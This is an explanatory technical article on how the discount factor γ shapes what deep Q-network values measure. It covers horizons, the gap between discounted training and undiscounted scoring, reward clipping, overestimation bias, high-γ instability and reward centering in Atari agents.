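# The Discount Factor and What a Deep Q-Value Measures

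## What is a Q-value, and where does the discount factor enter it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates, for each action available to the agent, how much reward will follow if the agent takes it. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight in that estimate.

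### States, rewards and returns

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is a description of the situation complete enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. The agent takes an action, receives a reward (a single number, often zero, sometimes negative), and moves to a new state. In a video game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are joystick positions, and the reward is the change in the score. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single play of the game.

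A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on. The plain version simply adds them up, and over a whole episode of a game it equals the final score. The discounted version is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In the discounted sum, the first reward counts in full, and a reward t steps later is multiplied by γ^t. Only the first reward counts when γ = 0, and the discounted and undiscounted sums are equal when γ = 1.

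Textbooks usually justify discounting with tasks that never end. If one agent earns 1 per step forever and another earns 2, both have an infinite undiscounted sum of rewards, so we can't use that sum to rank them. Any γ below 1 makes the discounted sum finite, provided the rewards are bounded. This reason doesn't apply to a game that always ends, because its undiscounted sum is already finite.

### The Q-value and its equation

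Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning in 1989, and *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that it converges. The paper defines the Q-value of an action a in a state s, under a policy π, as the expected discounted reward for taking a in s and following π from then on. "Expected" means averaged over any randomness in the environment and the policy. Q-values are useful because a need not be the action π would have picked, so they can be used to evaluate a single departure from the policy.

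Q∗ denotes the Q-values of an optimal policy. Several policies may be optimal, but they all share the same Q∗. An agent that knew Q∗ could act optimally without planning by taking the action with the highest Q∗ in every state. This is called the greedy policy. It uses only the values for the current state, but it still accounts for the future because each value includes discounted future rewards.

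What makes Q∗ learnable is that its values at neighbouring states constrain one another. The constraint is the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over chance, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. γ multiplies the next state's value but not r. The higher powers of γ in the long sum come from applying the equation repeatedly, because the next state's value includes γ times the value of the state after that.

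Q-learning turns the equation into a procedure. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, filled with arbitrary guesses. After every step it adjusts the entry for the action it just took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target in square brackets. Only the r in that target is a new observation. The rest comes from the table's current estimate for the next state, and learning from such an estimate is called bootstrapping. γ therefore defines the sum that the table should eventually hold and also sets how heavily each update depends on an estimate that may be wrong. Most of the difficulty in choosing γ comes from this dual role.

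Watkins and Dayan showed that the table converges to Q∗ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must also shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The table converges to the Q∗ for the γ used in the update, so tables trained with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 converge to different values, each correct for its own γ.

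Their main proof assumes γ below 1. They also sketch an extension to γ = 1 for environments where the agent eventually gets trapped in a goal state, whatever it does. The certainty of being trapped then keeps the values finite, as discounting does when γ is below 1.

### A corridor worked by hand

Suppose an agent starts in the first cell of a corridor of n cells and can step forward or back. Stepping back in the first cell leaves it where it is. Stepping forward out of the last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives no reward. An agent that walks straight ahead receives the reward on its n-th step.

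We can use the Bellman equation to compute the values backward from the last cell, where stepping forward is worth 1. One cell earlier, it is worth 0 + γ · 1 = γ, and one cell before that, it is worth γ². In the first cell, n − 1 cells from the last, it is worth γⁿ⁻¹.

| Step on which the reward comes | Q-value at the start, γ = 0.9 | Q-value at the start, γ = 0.99 | Plain score |
|---|---|---|---|
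| n = 10 | 0.387 | 0.914 | 1 |
| n = 100 | 0.00003 | 0.370 | 1 |

The same walk earns a score of 1 in every case, but its Q-value ranges from 0.9 to almost 0, depending on the discount factor γ. We also cannot tell from a Q-value alone whether a reward is delayed or uncertain. At γ = 0.99, a Q-value of 0.37 could mean a certain reward of 1 on the hundredth step or a 37 per cent chance of the same reward on the next step.

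Some Atari games give a reward only after many decisions. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, count about 70 decisions to reach the key in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and about 600 in the correct order to get the gun in *Private Eye*. At γ = 0.99, a reward on the seventieth decision has a weight of 0.50 at the start, and a reward on the six-hundredth has a weight of about 0.002.

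An agent can still behave well when its Q-values are small. Stepping back in the first cell wastes a step, so its Q-value is γ^n, which is lower than the Q-value of stepping forward for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. So with exact Q-values, the greedy agent walks straight to the reward whether γ is 0.9 or 0.99.

The greedy rule can fail in the corridor when γ = 1. If the episode has no time limit, stepping back and stepping forward are both worth exactly 1, because the agent can still collect the reward later. The greedy rule cannot choose between them, and an agent that breaks the tie badly could stay in the first cell forever. Watkins and Dayan's extension to γ = 1 also does not cover the corridor, since an agent that keeps stepping back never reaches the goal.

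If every entry starts at 0, α = 1, and the agent always walks forward, the first episode changes only the last cell's entry, which becomes 1. In the second episode, the entry for the cell before it becomes γ. The reward's influence moves back one cell per episode and shrinks by a factor of γ each time, so the first cell's entry stays at 0 until episode n.

### From the table to a deep Q-network

A table doesn't work well for a video game because almost every screen is new. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a separate copy on each of 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, with the same design and settings. DQN reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of the games.

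The network takes in four recent screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and has one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each output is the estimated Q-value of that action, so one pass through the network yields all of them. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared error

( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

This is the Q-learning target again, with γ in the same place. When the episode ends at that step, there is no next state, so the target is r alone. Mnih and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for every game.

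The convergence proof does not cover Q-learning with neural networks. Watkins and Dayan had warned that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with anything other than a look-up table, and neural networks had a reputation for making it unstable or divergent. DQN uses two techniques to counter this.

The replay memory stores the last million frames of experience. Each entry records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The learning step draws a random batch of 32 entries instead of using the latest experience. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so learning from them in order would skew the weights towards the current situation. Random draws break up that correlation and let the network learn from the same experience many times.

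The other device is the target network, whose parameters are the θ⁻ in the formula. Changing one entry in a table leaves the others alone, but a network update that raises the value of one state tends to raise the value of the next state as well. That raises the target, which pushes the first state's value up further. To slow this loop, Mnih and colleagues computed the targets with an older copy of the network, which they refreshed only after a fixed number of updates.

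During training, the agent sees the screen, computes its Q-values and takes the action with the highest one, unless it acts at random to explore, which it does with probability ε. It then stores what happened, draws a batch from memory, computes targets with the old copy of the network, and adjusts the weights slightly. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there for the rest of training. For the final tests they set it to 0.05, so the agent still acted at random 5% of the time.

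### Trained on one sum, judged by another

Those final tests consisted of 30 plays of each game, of up to five minutes each, and the reported result was the game score. No γ enters into it. The agent made one decision every four frames, at 60 frames a second, which comes to 4,500 decisions in a full five-minute play. A point won on the last of them adds as much to the reported score as a point won on the first. In a discounted sum taken from the start of play with γ = 0.99, its weight is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. (There were smaller mismatches too: in training, the loss of a life counted as the end of an episode, and rewards were capped in size.)

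Researchers still train with a discount and evaluate without one. Lintunen and Machado's agent Wayfarer, which learns by a descendant of DQN's method, uses γ = 0.99. Its episodes last up to 27,000 decisions, and they report its mean undiscounted return per episode. The practice is also common outside Atari and Q-learning. On MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simulated bodies learn to run without falling, researchers commonly train with a discount and always evaluate without one, according to *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021). *Markov flow policy* (2024) calls this mismatch "train-test bias".

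The usual reason for not training on the score itself is that training becomes unstable. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) gives this as a reason why deep reinforcement learning nearly always involves discounting, even where the true goal is a plain sum. On this view, γ is a training setting rather than part of the task. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) describes it as something to tune for better performance on the true objective, much like a learning rate. The paper calls the objective the agent optimises the "learning metric" and the one its designer judges it by the "performance metric". A policy that is best for the learning metric may lose score on the performance metric, and the paper calls this loss the metric gap.

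The training discount is the γ in the learning update. The evaluation discount is the γ used to judge the resulting policy, and it is 1 for a designer who counts the plain score. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) writes them as γ_train and γ_eval and asks researchers to state both. Castro argues that algorithms in a comparison may use different training discounts but must share the same evaluation discount. Without a shared evaluation discount, there is no way to say which of two policies is better when each is optimal for its own γ.

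The evaluation discount can be less than 1. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) set it to 0.99 for their small grid-world experiments and then trained with lower values. Their goal was the discounted sum itself, so a training discount of 0.99 would have matched it exactly. For an Atari designer who wants points, training with 0.99 is already a compromise because the game score is undiscounted.

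## How far ahead does a deep Q-value look, and does the trained network deliver it?

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the weight γ^t on a reward t steps ahead shrinks by the same proportion each step but never reaches zero. How far ahead a Q-value extends is therefore set by convention, usually as the horizon, 1/(1−γ).

### The horizon in decisions and in seconds

The formula comes from adding up the weights. Their total is S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). An agent that earns 1 point per step forever therefore has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ), the same as its undiscounted total over 1/(1−γ) steps. This horizon is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999.

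The first h steps carry a share 1 − γ^h of the total weight. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent. The share within the horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps is about the same for any γ close to 1, because γ^(1/(1−γ)) approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. More than a third of the weight therefore lies beyond the horizon. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 300 steps to cover 95 per cent of the weight and about 460 to cover 99 per cent. The half-life, the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one, is ln 2 / (−ln γ), which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

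DQN makes 15 decisions per second of play on the emulator that *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced, so its horizon of 100 decisions lasts 6.7 seconds and its half-life is 4.6 seconds. A five-minute game is 45 horizons long.

Horizons have not lengthened steadily since DQN. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) kept γ at 0.99 for Double DQN, which corrects a bias in DQN's estimates. Ape-X DQfD, the agent in *Observe and Look Further* (2018), raised it to 0.999. R2D2, a 2019 agent with a recurrent memory, uses 0.997 by default, according to *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021). *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also uses 0.997, for an agent that plays *Pong*.

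Several recent papers again use a discount factor of 0.99, including Nagarajan, White and Machado's *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). *Physical Atari* (2026), in which robots play the games, also uses 0.99 but applies the discount at every frame.

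| Agent | Year | γ | Horizon in steps | Horizon in seconds | Weight of a reward one minute away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 | 0.0001 |
| Double DQN | 2015 | 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 | 0.0001 |
| Ape-X DQfD | 2018 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 67 | 0.41 |
| R2D2 | 2019 | 0.997 | 333 | 22 | 0.07 |
| *Pong* agent in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* | 2025 | 0.997 | 333 | 22 | 0.07 |
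| Deep Double Q-learning | 2025 | 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 | 0.0001 |
| Agents in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* | February 2026 | 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 | 0.0001 |
| *Physical Atari* | June 2026 | 0.99 per frame | 100 frames | 1.7 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Agent in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* | August 2026 | 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 | 0.0001 |

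The times in seconds assume 60 frames per second in every row. For Ape-X DQfD, R2D2 and the February 2026 agents, they also assume the usual four frames per decision. Agent57, a successor of R2D2, is not in the table because it switches between several discount factors during training.

The robot's row has the same γ as DQN's, but its horizon is a quarter as long in seconds, because the horizon in seconds also depends on the length of a step. A per-frame γ of about 0.9975 would match DQN's horizon.

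The evaluation games in Nagarajan and colleagues' work show how short 6.7 seconds is. They stop each game after 30 minutes and use the network's own estimate in place of whatever would have come next. That estimate gets a weight below 0.005 for over 98 per cent of the moves in such a game, and it matters only for moves in about the last 35 seconds.

### A world that could end at any step

Discounting also has an exact interpretation as risk. Suppose rewards are not discounted, but the episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. The agent then collects r_t, the reward t steps after the first, with probability γ^t. Its expected sum of rewards is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted return. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, develop this interpretation from a 1998 argument by Peter Sozou and treat γ as the probability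 per step that the episode continues.

So a Q-value at γ = 0.99 is the expected plain score in a copy of the game that has a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each decision. The horizon of 100 decisions is also the average length of this game. The chance that it lasts a full minute is about 1 in 8,500.

The imagined risk is the same in every state, and no action can lower it. It adds to the game's real dangers, which the Q-value already includes by averaging over outcomes. If the agent has a real 2 per cent chance of losing the game at each step, its chance of surviving a step under both risks is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97, and the effective horizon drops from 100 steps to about 34. Fedus and colleagues call a known, constant risk a strong assumption, and an agent that is unsure of the risk should discount along a different curve, such as a hyperbolic one.

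This is why a delayed reward and an uncertain one could have the same Q-value in the corridor. The size of the reward enters the mix too. With γ = 0.99, all of the following prospects have a Q-value of 1:

| What follows the action | Expected plain score | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point at once, for certain | 1 | 1 |
| A 10 per cent chance of 10 points at once | 1 | 1 |
| 2 points after 69 steps, for certain | 2 | 1 |
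| A 10 per cent chance of 100 points after 229 steps | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 points on every step, forever | unlimited | 1 |

A greedy agent has no reason to prefer any of these to another, even though their plain scores range from 1 to infinity.

### Horizons of other kinds

Value functions that count reward only up to a fixed number of steps can show when that reward is expected. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) trains a separate value function for each number of steps h, which predicts the sum of the next h rewards. The target for the h-step function is the reward plus the next state's value for h − 1 steps, and the value for zero steps is 0 by definition. Since every sum is finite, γ can be 1 even in a task that never ends. For a fixed policy, the value for 100 steps minus the value for 99 is the expected reward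 on the hundredth step, which can't be recovered from an ordinary Q-value.

The two kinds of value nearly agree when the cut-off is far enough away. If no reward exceeds R in size and both values use the same γ, they differ by at most γ^h · R/(1−γ), where h is the number of steps before the cut-off. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, a cut-off at 100 steps can leave out up to 37 out of a possible 100, and a cut-off at 460 steps can leave out about 1.

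Stability is another advantage. No value function here learns from its own estimates, so the feedback loop that DQN's target network is meant to slow down cannot start. However, the value function for every horizon must be updated at every step. When the policy is fixed, De Asis and colleagues can skip most of the intermediate horizons, which cuts the work for a 100-step horizon from 100 operations to 19. Skipping horizons is harder when the agent is also improving its policy, because the best action may differ between horizons and the agent needs the one for each.

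The phrase "effective horizon" has been used in two senses, which has caused some confusion. Fedus and colleagues use it for the time scale that γ sets. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use it for roughly how many steps an agent must search exhaustively before it can evaluate the rest well enough by random play. Their test procedure tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each one with m random playouts, and picks the first action of the best sequence. Their effective horizon combines k and m, and the amount of experience the procedure needs grows exponentially with it.

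The effective horizon measures how hard an environment is to learn by random exploration. Laidlaw and colleagues use no discounting, setting γ to 1 throughout. The effective horizon can be short even when the discounting horizon would have to be long. In 104 of the 155 deterministic environments they examined, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the best average result when followed by random play, so one step of search was enough however far off the rewards were. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to stochastic environments.

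### What the training targets add up

The Bellman equation defines the quantity described so far. A trained network estimates the quantity set by its training targets, and common design choices change those targets.

DQN and Double DQN clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that one learning rate works for games whose scores differ by orders of magnitude. If every nonzero reward in a game is at least 1 in magnitude, the Q-value becomes a discounted count of scoring events, with penalties subtracted. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent trained this way may maximise how often it scores instead of how much.

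Reward clipping can visibly change an agent's behaviour. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), a Double DQN agent trained on the full rewards of *Time Pilot* learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which advances the game to the next level and earns many points. Schaul and colleagues say clipping makes some games, such as *Bowling* and *Skiing*, impossible to solve. They also note that agents trained on clipped rewards tend to do well overall, because many Atari games are designed in a way that suits collecting many rewards of any size.

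Later agents, including R2D2 and Agent57, keep the full rewards and compress the values instead, as *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. Their networks output a squashed version of the Q-value, which flattens out as values grow. Converting this output back to points may not recover the true average. Van Seijen and colleagues explain that averaging logarithms and then converting back underestimates the average when outcomes are random. With a plain logarithm, a coin flip between 1 and 100 comes back as 10 instead of 50.5. Their method avoids this by averaging random outcomes on the ordinary scale before taking the logarithm.

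Treating a lost life as the end of the episode shortens the future that the Q-value covers. The target after a fatal move is then the immediate reward alone, although the game goes on. Suppose an agent scores 1 point now and another every 20 decisions, which is worth about 5.5 at γ = 0.99. If it loses a life and resumes scoring after a three-second pause, its prospects are really worth about 3.5, but the training target counts them as 0. *Observe and Look Further* notes that this makes agents risk averse. (In a game that mostly hands out penalties it would have the opposite effect, since an early end is worth 0 and survival is worth less.)

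The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to end an episode when the agent loses a life. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for such agents, found that doing so raised scores in some of the simpler games, but cites earlier work in which it hurt performance in others because the agent could not learn the full consequences of losing a life. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends ending episodes only when the game is over, and Nagarajan and colleagues follow that advice. Their Q-values therefore cover a different stretch of the game from those of Mnih and colleagues, even though both groups use γ = 0.99.

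Multi-step targets change whose behaviour the Q-value describes. Instead of bootstrapping after one reward, the agent adds up n recorded rewards first:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max Q(sₙ, a′)

Multi-step targets still discount rewards correctly, but the recorded rewards came from an agent following an older policy and making some random moves to explore. If the agent explored on 10 per cent of its decisions, a ten-step target has a 61 per cent chance of including at least one random move after the first action. Without a correction, the Q-value estimates the return from following the old behaviour for those steps and then acting greedily. Schaul and colleagues train with uncorrected multi-step targets, which are common because they speed up learning.

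### How far back a reward has reached

Early in training, Q-values don't yet reflect rewards as far ahead as γ allows. In the corridor example, the reward's influence moved back one cell per episode. More generally, if all estimates start at zero and every state gets one full update per round, the Q-values after k rounds include only the rewards of the next k steps. De Asis and colleagues show that, with identical starting values, a fixed-horizon learner for H steps and an ordinary one make the same updates for the first H − 1 steps. At first, then, a discounted learner behaves like one with a sharp cut-off that moves outward as training continues.

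DQN's target network slows this down further. Since the targets come from a frozen copy of the network, a reward's effect can move back only about one decision each time the agent refreshes the copy. Double DQN refreshes it every 10,000 decisions in its standard setting, so a reward takes about a million decisions to affect estimates 100 decisions earlier. That is 18 hours of play, or 2 per cent of training. Nagarajan and colleagues refresh every 60,000 decisions, which raises the figure to 12 per cent. These figures are rough, because raising the value of one screen also raises the values of similar screens, which lets some of the effect spread faster. Using n-step targets speeds it up by a factor of n.

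A network's starting values can also slow learning. *Skiing* imposes a large penalty on every step, so its true values are far below zero, while a new network's outputs are close to zero. Schaul and colleagues found that it can take 500 million frames, equal to 96 days of continuous play, before the average estimate is accurate. When they started the output layer at the average return seen so far, the agent passed human level in under 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57.

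### Estimates checked against actual returns

The best-known error in trained Q-values is overestimation, which comes from the maximum in the target. Suppose all actions in a state are equally good, and the network overestimates some and underestimates others. The largest estimate is then too high. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the largest of m estimates exceeds the true value by (m−1)/(m+1) on average, which is 0.6 for 4 actions and 0.89 for 18. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that the bias doesn't require independent errors. If the errors in a state sum to zero and their mean square is C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states.

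To test this in practice, they trained DQN under Mnih and colleagues' original conditions and recorded its average estimate over evaluation phases of 125,000 decisions. Then they ran the best learned policy for several episodes and computed the actual discounted return from every state it visited. The network is supposed to predict this return, so discounting does not explain the gap between them. Without bias, the two averages would agree. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, they became so large that the comparison needed a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose sharply.

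Double DQN splits the maximum into two steps. The current network picks the best next action, and the older target network supplies its value:

r + γ · Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

If the current network overrates an action by chance, the other network is less likely to overrate it too. The estimates came out much closer to the actual returns. The median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100 per cent. In *Asterix* the score rose from 70 to 180 per cent. Scores fell in some games, including *Centipede*, where the raw score halved. DQN had played *Pong* optimally while slightly overestimating its returns, so a network with biased estimates can still have a good policy.

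Three years later, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, tested Q-value estimates against the limit set by the horizon. With rewards clipped to 1 and γ = 0.99, no true Q-value can exceed 100. They ran 336 variants of DQN on 57 games, three times each, and counted how many runs ever produced an estimate above that limit. With basic Q-learning targets and no target network, 61 per cent did. Double DQN's targets reduced this to around 10 per cent. Longer multi-step targets also helped. Among the basic Q-learning runs, 94 per cent exceeded the limit when bootstrapping after one step, and 21 per cent after ten.

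Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, and none grew without bound. Agents with impossible values tended to play worse. But some had estimates around 1,000, at least ten times too high, and still played reasonably well, apparently because the estimates ranked the actions roughly correctly. The runs lasted only about 20 million frames, compared with 200 million in the Double DQN experiments, so they are better evidence about early training than about finished agents.

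Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) measured overestimation in agents trained for the full 200 million frames. They averaged the predicted Q-values over completed evaluation games and subtracted the average discounted return that followed, with rewards clipped as in training. Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games, because its target network is only an older copy of the current network and the two share many of their errors. The exception was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agents found no rewards.

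Their own method trains two sets of Q-values on different batches of experience, and each set evaluates the actions the other picks. It reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and scored 31 per cent higher than Double DQN on their aggregate measure. Giving each set its own network reduced the bias further, often so much that the estimates became too low, but the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23 per cent. In tests on 11 games, they also gave each network its own replay memory. Overestimation fell further, but the agents played substantially worse.

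## What goes wrong in training when the discount factor is very high or very low?

Almost all the Atari agents described so far use a γ between 0.99 and 0.999. Training often fails when γ is above or below that range, but for different reasons.

### Slow learning and growing errors near 1

If every Q-value in a table is off by at most D, replacing them all at once with r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), averaged over random outcomes, leaves each off by at most γD. The reward r adds no error, and the maximum over the next actions is off by at most D, because changing each number in a set by up to D changes the largest by at most D. Multiplying by γ shrinks that bound to γD. This makes the update a γ-contraction, a property that *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) states both for this update and for the one that evaluates a fixed policy.

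After k updates, the error is at most γ^k · D, where D is the starting error. Reducing the error to 1 per cent of D takes at most 44 updates at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. At γ = 1, the bound stays at D, so it no longer guarantees that the error will shrink.

A network can't carry out these updates exactly. If each update adds an error of up to ε, the total error can grow to ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ), which is ε times the horizon. An error of 0.01 per update can grow to 1 at γ = 0.99 and to 10 at γ = 0.999.

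Acting on wrong Q-values can lower the agent's return by more than the error in the values. If the Q-values are off by up to δ, the greedy action can be worse than the best one by as much as 2δ. The agent may make such a mistake in every state it visits, so its discounted return can fall short by as much as 2δ/(1−γ). With δ = ε/(1−γ), this worst-case loss grows with the square of the horizon. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Centering* that the known bounds on how much experience Q-learning needs also involve powers of 1/(1−γ).

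These are worst cases, and in practice some errors could cancel out. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured what happens when a DQN is trained on a combination lock, a task with a row of states and two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and the agent loses 1 point per step until the lock opens. They set γ to 1 and varied the length of the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, so the lock's length takes the place of the horizon in the bound.

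They compared a DQN that bootstraps after every step with one that bootstraps after 64 steps. In the longest lock, information about the end has to pass through about 4,096 successive estimates in the one-step version and 64 in the other. Both networks matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step network's Q-values were much further from the true ones, so a low training loss is poor evidence that the Q-values are right. The one-step network's errors grew with distance from the end, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

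Park and colleagues found the same weakness at a much larger scale. They trained four standard methods on recorded behaviour from simulated robots, with up to a billion transitions per task. No method solved all four tasks, and enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters did not fix this. Switching that method to multi-step targets, with the network size unchanged, improved it substantially on many of the tasks.

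Multi-step targets also reflect the recorded behaviour, which may be poor. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends a target through a recorded action only if the network's value estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimate for the best of several plausible alternatives. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) instead adds a penalty when estimates many steps apart violate an inequality that optimal values must satisfy. Shortening the problem itself is riskier because, according to *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training only on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

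### Neighbouring states with nearly equal values

A high γ also makes the values of consecutive states hard to tell apart. In the corridor, the values of neighbouring cells differ by 10 per cent at γ = 0.9 and by 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999. This strengthens the feedback loop that DQN's target network is meant to slow down. In the extreme case where the network always gives a state and its successor the same value, training repeatedly on one transition with a reward of 1 would push that value to 1/(1−γ), or 1,000 at γ = 0.999. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* likewise concludes that replaying a single transition inflates its value only up to a limit, which depends on the size of the rewards and γ.

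The Ape-X DQfD agent in *Observe and Look Further* can use γ = 0.999 because its training adds a penalty for changing the estimate of the next state's value. Without the penalty, the agent learned faster at first, but then its performance collapsed and the program often crashed with numerical errors.

Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026), in *Short-to-Long*, calculated how γ changes the effect of such disturbances on the current target. A change in the estimate for a state k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k and by a factor that doesn't depend on γ. For a state 32 steps ahead, the effect is 21 times larger at γ = 0.99 than at 0.9. In a simplified model of a network with shared features, the largest learning step that keeps training stable is 11.6 times smaller at 0.99.

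Their remedy keeps γ = 0.99 for choosing actions but adds three other networks with horizons of 4, 12 and 35 steps. Each of these learns its own Q-values and passes its internal features to the main network, but the main network's errors cannot alter it. The combination beat a single network on 40 of 57 Atari games. Scores fell when all four networks used 0.99, so some of the gain came from the short horizons. A single network widened to the same total size also did worse.

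### A large constant that hides small differences

Values also grow as γ approaches 1. For a task that never ends, the discounted value of a state s under a fixed policy splits into three parts:

V(s) = ρ/(1−γ) + D(s) + e(s)

Here ρ is the average reward, assumed to be the same wherever the agent starts. D(s) is the differential value, the expected total by which the rewards after s exceed or fall short of that average. The remainder e(s) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Q-values split in the same way.

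Naik and colleagues illustrate this with three states in a loop, from A to B to C and back to A. Moving from A to B earns 3 points and the other two moves earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 point per step.

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | A minus B | Difference as a share of A's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 19% |
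| 0.99 | 101.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 1,001.0 | 999.0 | 1,000.0 | 2.0 | 0.2% |

The constant ρ/(1−γ) doesn't affect the choice of action, because it is the same for every action. But the learner has to estimate it separately for every state and action, and a small percentage error in that estimate can be larger than the difference in value between actions. At γ = 0.999, an error of 0.2 per cent is enough to make A and B look equal.

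Reward centering removes most of the constant by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from every reward. The Q-learning target becomes

r − R̄ + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Each update to a Q-value also moves R̄ slightly in the same direction. A plain average of past rewards, though simpler, would estimate the average reward of the exploring agent instead of the greedy policy. An error of c in R̄ leaves an offset of c/(1−γ) in every Q-value, which doesn't change the ranking of actions but slows learning.

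A centered Q-value therefore measures how much more or less reward the agent will collect than the average, R̄, with later differences discounted. Adding R̄/(1−γ) gives the ordinary Q-value.

Naik and colleagues tested centering on a task where the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers and earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 points per accepted job. Without centering, the typical size of the learned values was 27 at γ = 0.9, 268 at 0.99 and 1,434 at 0.999. The first two figures imply an average reward of about 2.7, so the values at 0.999 should have been near 2,700. The values in the table had apparently reached only about half that size. With centering, the values stayed below 1 and performance did not drop at high γ. Centering also helped a DQN on two small control tasks.

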